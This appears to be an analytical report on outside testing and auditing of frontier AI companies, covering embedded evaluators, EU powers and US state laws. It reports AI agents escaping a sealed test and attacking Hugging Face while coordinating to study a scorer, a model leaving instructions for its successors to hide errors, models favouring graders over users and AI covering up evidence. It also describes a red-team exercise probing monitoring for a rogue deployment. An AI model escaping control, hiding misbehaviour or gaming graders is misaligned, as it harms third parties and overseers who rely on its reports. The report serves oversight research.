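Researchers can also test a released model without asking anyone. They have no relationship with the developer to protect, and the developer can't choose them for their friendliness. But they face legal risks. *IBIB* checked the terms of providers it might use and found that some expressly prohibited benchmarking. Someone who tests safeguards by asking for dangerous material may also break acceptable-use rules. The company could close the account, which ends the research, or sue. In the United States, researchers who get past technical controls may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorized access to computers.

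A safe harbor is a promise, made in advance by a company or in law, not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. The rules might require them to report a flaw privately before publishing it and to stay away from other users' data. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a call for such protection at a workshop on outside testing. Uninvited researchers have no contract that could include it, but testers invited by a company can get something similar by agreement. For example, OpenAI stopped its system from banning UK AISI's accounts, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends including legal protection in the contract before a review starts. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators inside companies to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

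Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. A university or public body could register researchers before they begin testing, because a company that handled registration itself would again decide who may test its product. The company could still block an account that was causing damage, as long as it gave reasons and the researcher could appeal.

A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or excuse harm to anyone else. If a researcher's AI agent broke into a stranger's database, as models did during Irregular's tests, the developer's safe harbor would not protect the researcher from legal claims by the database's owner. A law could offer wider protection, but legislators would probably, and rightly, exclude attacks on people who never agreed to take part.

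Legal protection also doesn't give researchers a helpful-only model, access to the chain of thought or permission to fine-tune. Uninvited researchers mostly find faults in products that people already use, which can still be valuable. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly to endorse it. According to Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI and so has some interest in its success, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

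## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company, with continuing access to its systems, staff and records, much like an employee's. Unlike a researcher who tests public products, they can examine how a training run went, what the company's own AI agents did recently and whether anyone followed up on a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' systems that summer.

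### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before public release. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment, in which it runs inside the company without anyone controlling it, or tamper with its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, a model may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

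Training records can also contain evidence that the finished model doesn't show. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. If a later test finds no such behaviour, the developer may have trained it away, or the model may have learned to conceal it better. An evaluator with the training records is more likely to be able to tell which. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports, from joint work with OpenAI, that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) goes on. An evaluator has to compare checkpoints from different stages of training to see such a trend.

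Companies could fix part of this without embedding anyone, by giving ordinary testers earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. Embedding also gives evaluators access to records and the people who can explain them. Apollo Research accepts that developers know more about their own training runs than any outsider could learn, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one group of specialists could serve several developers. Such a group could also read sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which the public would have more reason to believe than the company's own. Apollo would gain a lot of work from this arrangement, but its argument about skills is sound.

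Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system and then to many agents adds sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she said. Examining a whole company goes a step further, so an evaluator's findings will more often be judgements than scores.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Apollo's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that should have been sealed. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy for a package registry, a service that supplies software. They then reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the models' actions, and the attack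 involved four accounts on four outside services.

METR investigated alongside Redwood Research and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Press accounts such as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describe the agents as trying to cheat on a benchmark. METR thought their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are studying the scorer.

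No pre-release test of a finished model could have uncovered this attack. It happened during the company's own testing, and it involved hundreds of agents working together, while most outside tests give a task to one agent at a time.

METR called its investigation "brief". Anyone who investigates after an incident depends heavily on the records that remain, and METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It said companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security. For future incidents, METR proposes examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. It is also investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

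Apollo is right that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the attack, but embedded evaluators might not have caught it either. OpenAI's own staff had full access, yet according to the company's technical report on the incident, they found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A handful of outsiders could have caught it only if they had been watching that particular test. They could more plausibly have helped earlier, by reviewing how OpenAI isolated its tests and asking who was monitoring the agents.

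### What METR found with deeper access

METR's access to Anthropic grew in stages. In October 2025 it reviewed the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic shared unredacted and redacted drafts. METR still had to take many of the company's claims on good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

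For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR went further and put a person inside Anthropic to carry out the three-week attack on the company's monitoring mentioned at the start. According to *Landmark new METR report*, by the career-advice nonprofit and podcast producer 80,000 Hours, his instructions were to imagine that he was an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. 80,000 Hours discusses the report in terms of motive, opportunity and means. A model might have a motive to seize more computing power. It might have an opportunity if staff run agents in "YOLO mode", which lets them act without asking for approval at each step. On means, 80,000 Hours calls the agents "brilliant idiots".

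A person playing the role of the model can find gaps in the monitoring, and METR's attacker found several. The exercise can't show whether a real model would try to use those gaps, or would make some foolish mistake in the attempt. To find that out, evaluators need tests of the model itself and records of what it has done inside the company.

In November 2026 METR published a review of how fast AI development was speeding up inside Anthropic. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained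 much of the acceleration.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders could not have discovered this from Anthropic's public documents. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial interest in how the finding looked.

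Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His concern about a roadmap is reasonable. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

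McCandlish described this review as separate from the company's embedded evaluators, but it is the best public evidence so far of what those evaluators might achieve.

### From promises to programmes

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve models more slowly and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum cites similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

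The Forum published its minimum conditions on 18 September. Besides the independence and editorial control discussed above, the signatories want companies to embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak to a company's board promptly, without anyone filtering what they say. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including to systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The signatories allow exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

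On the same day, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

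The main dispute was over publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started receiving employee-like access.

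OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, the best documented of OpenAI's four.

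| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Offices, company hardware and internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, checkpoints, training results and monitoring records relevant to the agreed claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
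| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team as colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and Apollo can suggest others |
| Scope | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models working against their developer |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months |
| Funding | METR's own donations | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
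| Publication | No company veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |

Neither company has a legal duty to keep its evaluators. OpenAI can let Apollo's pilot end after four months, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access if it accepted the bad publicity.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to show are true: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, the model never tried it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The credibility of the third claim depends largely on the fourth. If a model made three attempts and the monitors had an even chance of noticing each one, they would miss all three one time in eight, and the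 company could honestly report that it had seen nothing.

OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will choose its own priorities within agreed limits. It can query checkpoints and read transcripts from training. It has also tentatively agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

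### The programmes against the minimum conditions

METR meets the condition on independence better than Accenture does because it takes no money from Anthropic, although it does get free access to models. Its donors include UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

Accenture appears to fail the condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in the same announcement that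 pooled or government funding would be better.

The amounts make this more troubling. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Their combined investment would be about $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in its recent six-month campaign. Much of the money may go to things other than testing Claude, but the evaluator with the weakest claim to independence may still end up with the most staff.

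Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a different doubt. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps to debug a training run is poorly placed to judge the result. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

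Anthropic comes close to giving the access the signatories asked for, since METR's team sees roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except for details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. To limit leaks in the other direction, METR keeps the team's work from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that fewer people can check the team's reasoning.

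The publication terms are harder to compare. Both companies can require redactions, and both evaluators can tell the public that redactions have affected a report. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. A careful reader would become suspicious but wouldn't learn about the monitor. The rule has some justification because employees can be wrong or have grudges, but a right of reply would address that while withholding less from the public.

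Anthropic's terms are also much weaker for SecureBio, which can't publish without approval. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

OpenAI's evaluators are more varied than Anthropic's, coming from four organizations with different specialities. Apollo and METR will both study misaligned behaviour in training, so the public might be able to compare two independent views if both evaluators are allowed to discuss their disagreements. Anthropic has fewer evaluators at work but is in early talks with several more organizations, including Hugging Face.

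Three senior people from Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter, and Transluce then joined a programme that doesn't meet the letter's conditions. Transluce may reasonably have decided that partial access was better than none. But its choice suggests that the letter alone gives evaluators little bargaining power, even though some of the field's best-known researchers signed it.

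### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme, praises its choice of partners and notes that the company set it up voluntarily. But he objects that it isn't what Altman promised, because the assessors don't have employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than Altman's pledge. It doesn't mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it, though he hopes the pilot will lead to a fuller programme. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

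Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access has a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she added. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could deter employees who are worried about a safety problem, since they may not want a manager to know they made contact.

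OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

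Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. Ordinary employees don't need permission to speak to each colleague, and they can read internal messages. Altman himself used the term "employee-like", so OpenAI can't blame its critics for setting too high a standard.

A narrow programme could still produce good work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims, and OpenAI's pilot follows that design. Six evaluators with four clear claims to test and the relevant training data may learn more in four months than they would with access to everything and no particular question. But OpenAI helps choose the claims, the models and the period, so the evaluators may not examine a problem just outside that scope. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but this helps only with data within the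 scope.

### How much assurance the arrangements give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rate how much confidence people can place in an audit's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 instead describe what a tester receives.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of practice as of January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 they take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider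 AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

METR's November review of Anthropic was close to AAL-2 in method. METR analysed internal data, interviewed staff and contradicted the company's public account, so it did not rely only on what Anthropic said. But the review concentrated on the speed of AI development, while AAL-2 requires a broader assessment of the company. METR's embedded team has wide enough access to reach AAL-2 if it examines Anthropic's practices as a whole.

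Apollo's pilot is harder to classify. It includes access to training data and checkpoints, which is more than outside testers usually get and suggests AAL-2. But its scope is limited and OpenAI has to confirm what staff say, which fits AAL-1 better. SecureBio's review of one chapter of a risk report probably belongs at AAL-1 too. None of these arrangements is close to AAL-4, because a company that controls which records and employees an evaluator can reach could still hide something important.

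These ratings are provisional, and the scale has its own bias because its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit if companies adopted it. It is still useful because it separates what evaluators saw from how far they had to trust the company, which announcements about "deep access" often don't distinguish between.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their main assumptions stop being true, which is a problem for short pilots. If Apollo shows that one training run did not reward subversion, that is weak evidence about the next run, which OpenAI may start before Apollo publishes. A series of four-month projects could leave most models without a current assessment.

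### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work in its offices to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect.

The biggest difference between bank examiners and METR's evaluators is legal power. A bank can't choose its examiners, narrow their questions or ask them to leave. In the United States, federal examiners can demand a bank's records, and the agencies they work for can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR's six people can do none of this. If Anthropic refused to fix a fault they had found, they could publish a critical report and hope that customers, investors or politicians reacted.

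Bank supervisors also have more people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents.

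The Hugging Face attack suggests he has a point. Six people each reading 500 messages a day would need 23 working days to get through the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, which is more than a quarter of a four-month pilot spent on a single incident. Evaluators can use software to search such records, but they would then have to check that it wasn't missing the most important ones. Krell thinks the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

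One advantage of embedded evaluators for the public is that METR can publish what it finds. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so depositors may never learn that supervisors were worried. However, a regulator can act on findings it keeps secret, while METR has little leverage except publicity. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than they would weaken a bank examiner, whose superiors read the full report.

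Regulators don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

AI companies could copy some features of bank supervision without waiting for a law. They could give evaluators direct access to the board, as the Forum's letter asks, and sign multiyear agreements that the company can't end during a dispute. They could also let an outside body choose the evaluators. Only legislation could grant the power to demand records from an unwilling company or to stop it from using a dangerous model.

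## Laws that require outside testing or audits

European Union officials can order an AI company to open a model for testing and fine it for refusing, which METR cannot do at Anthropic. No American law goes that far. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company followed its own safety rules but won't have to test its models. California and New York only require developers to disclose how they use outside testers.

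### The EU Code's duty to use outside evaluators

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them use their own staff. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice adds the duty to use outside evaluators. According to the European Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk, meaning harm large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes. A company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act, but could try to convince the Commission that internal tests were enough.

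The central promise of the EU's Code of Practice, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, is that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the company's own. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company must give them adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

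The Code lets a company do without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one that already meets the Code, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Both exceptions make sense. Repeating every test on a minor update, for example, would waste scarce specialists' time. But the comparison with an older model relies partly on benchmark scores, so a company's own tests can help excuse it from outside ones. The second exception could reward a company for offering bad terms. If it allows five days for a test that needs twenty, good evaluators may decline, and the company could report that nobody was available. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have to decide whether the search was reasonable.

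The AI Office receives the results in the company's report on the model, and the public gets a summary. If the results are bad, the company is the first to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the evaluators can't stop a launch.

### The Commission's power to test models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to test models without relying on the company's choice of evaluator. *Article 92* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, gives two grounds for this. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A request for access must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply, which can reach 3% of the company's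 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what the European Commission can request, including a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and permission to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a company can't comply by providing a connection too slow for testing. As written, these powers exceed METR's access at Anthropic, which normally excludes details of model architecture.

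The Commission can require the developer to turn off logs that would record the testing. This keeps the test questions from the developer, but without logs the developer may not notice if a model starts attacking a real network during a hacking test. The Commission would therefore have to monitor those tests itself.

The Commission can do this work itself or appoint independent experts from the scientific panel or through a public call. It may keep a standing list of experts, which would save time when a worrying model appears. When judging the experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months.

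That last rule could be difficult to apply, because many of the best-qualified organizations have recently worked with a developer. SecureBio, for example, works for the Commission but has also tested models for OpenAI. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint SecureBio. If it disqualified every organization with a recent contract, it would have few experienced testers left.

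A provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. The Commission will end an appointment over such an objection only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This puts an evaluator in a much better position than depending on the company to invite it back.

After a bad result, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. In an ordinary case, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, before the Commission can fine it.

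The main limitation is that the Commission may test a model but doesn't have to. Companies don't need to pass a Commission test before launch. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish the findings it receives. These powers are therefore best suited to investigating a company that gives unsatisfactory answers, and the Code is still the main source of routine outside testing.

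### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

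From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the law's section on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A framework is a company's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess these risks, and the company must follow the framework it publishes.

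An auditor can therefore give a company a clean report even if nobody outside the company has tested a model. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every major model for biological risks, the auditor should notice if it skipped a test, and the state can fine it. But if the company promises outside tests only "where appropriate", it can skip many of them without breaking the law. The audit makes specific promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

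The law gives auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. It does not mention access to the model. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on its premises. These precautions are reasonable for a document review, although a ban on notes would make a long audit much harder.

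The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions where it can do so safely. But the law gives the two state offices no clear right to the full report, so officials may have to judge a company from a copy it has redacted itself.

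A bad audit can lead to a fine only if the attorney general sues, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005%, while a fine at the EU's 3% would be $600 million. The audit will probably influence large developers more through bad publicity than through fines.

Cooley (2026) sees SB 315 as a possible next phase of regulation, in which third parties verify what companies disclose, and compares it with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The comparison is fair, but annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. At the recent pace, AI companies would launch about ten record-setting models between audits. SB 315 also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published reports may not appear until well into 2028.

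### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois modeled much of its law on these two. All three laws require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report on outside evaluators' involvement. But neither the California law nor the New York law requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms.

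A company that used no outside evaluators can comply with these rules by saying so. The rules don't give evaluators a right to a helpful-only model, fine-tuning access or a minimum testing period. A bad test result also has no automatic effect on a launch. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for violations such as failing to publish a required document, making a false statement or breaking its own framework, but not solely because an outside tester found a dangerous capability.

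Disclosure still has some value. If one company reports tests by three organizations and its competitor reports none, journalists and customers can ask the competitor why. A false answer in a required report also carries a legal risk that one in a blog post doesn't. But the reports may contain little detail. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois transparency report must cover "the extent of any involvement" by third-party evaluators. A company could satisfy that wording with a list of names, without revealing that each evaluator had only three days.

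### California's rules for auditors

California also has two laws about auditors themselves, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designation. Applicants must present their qualifications, benchmarks and methods, and the agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. Designated organizations will report annually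 on their methods and relevant funding changes, but not on what they found in particular models.

The bill was much more ambitious when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies, for three-year terms, to set safety standards and certify models. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might also have protected developers from liability in civil cases involving their models. A January 2026 version, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a state commission on AI standards. A later draft, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 813*, included a separate "advanced safety standard". The legislature dropped all of these provisions.

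Under the final law, a court hearing a case about harm from an AI system may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell a jury that it passed an audit, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor. This compromise is sensible because it gives companies some reason to pay for a good audit without making the audit decisive.

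From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to give their client a report that includes any gaps in the evidence or access they had, and to keep their supporting records for at least ten years. Auditors who break the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general. The definition of an audit doesn't obviously cover tests of what a model can do, such as SecureBio's, unless they are part of a check on compliance with state law.

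Registered auditors may not audit their own work or take on a client if their relationship with it is likely to impair their independence. The first restriction could keep Goodfire from auditing the OpenAI training runs it helps to debug. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would probably count as a relationship likely to impair its independence. The narrower Illinois rule bars either the auditor or the client from having a "financial interest" in the other but doesn't define the term, so Accenture might argue that it covers only ownership stakes, not business partnerships.

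The legislature also weakened one of AB 1405's safeguards. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, individuals may not seek or accept such a job while working on the audit, but may do so once it ends. Former employees of the client must still wait a year before auditing work for which they had material responsibility.

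### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The draft Great American AI Act would authorize more money for CAISI and have the center license independent verification organizations nationally. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, creates any duties unless Congress passes it. Until then, federal testing stays voluntary under Executive Order 14409.

A federal law could also undo some of what the states have done. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of SB 315 only if that law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to its own or stronger. But this condition can't bind Congress, which could override the state law before the first audit in 2028.

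President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would face criticism and perhaps the president's disapproval.

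Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", but it is unclear whether Clayton's job includes checking the companies' audits. The public mostly has to rely on the companies' own announcements, which are useful but don't amount to monitoring. In November, for example, OpenAI said that its agreements with four evaluators support its commitments under the accord.

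### Whether companies would choose lenient auditors

Supporters of licensed private auditors think such auditors would let a government check far more companies than its own staff could. Even a small office could supervise a handful of auditors and withdraw the licence of a careless one. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported both Californian bills, calling them a "thoughtful and durable framework" for safety and accountability.

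Licensing can also discourage leniency. Suppose an auditor has six clients that pay the same amount, and it is certain to lose one of them if it writes a strict report. A lenient report would keep that client, but the auditor could lose its licence and all six. An auditor that cares only about money would therefore be lenient only if the chance of losing its licence were below one in six, so the regulator needs a realistic way to catch bad audits. California's laws don't provide much of one, because auditors give their reports to the client and the state may never see them. Illinois does better because anyone can read the redacted reports and compare auditors.

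Critics worry that companies will shop around for lenient auditors. Suppose a company has poor safety controls, and each available auditor has an independent 60% chance of judging them inadequate. If a regulator assigned one auditor at random, the company would get a bad report 60% of the time. If the company could sound out three auditors and hire the most lenient, it would get a bad report only when all three objected, or about 22% of the time. With five auditors, this falls to about 8%. If companies can choose their auditors this way, licensing more auditors would increase the supply of audits but make each one less informative.

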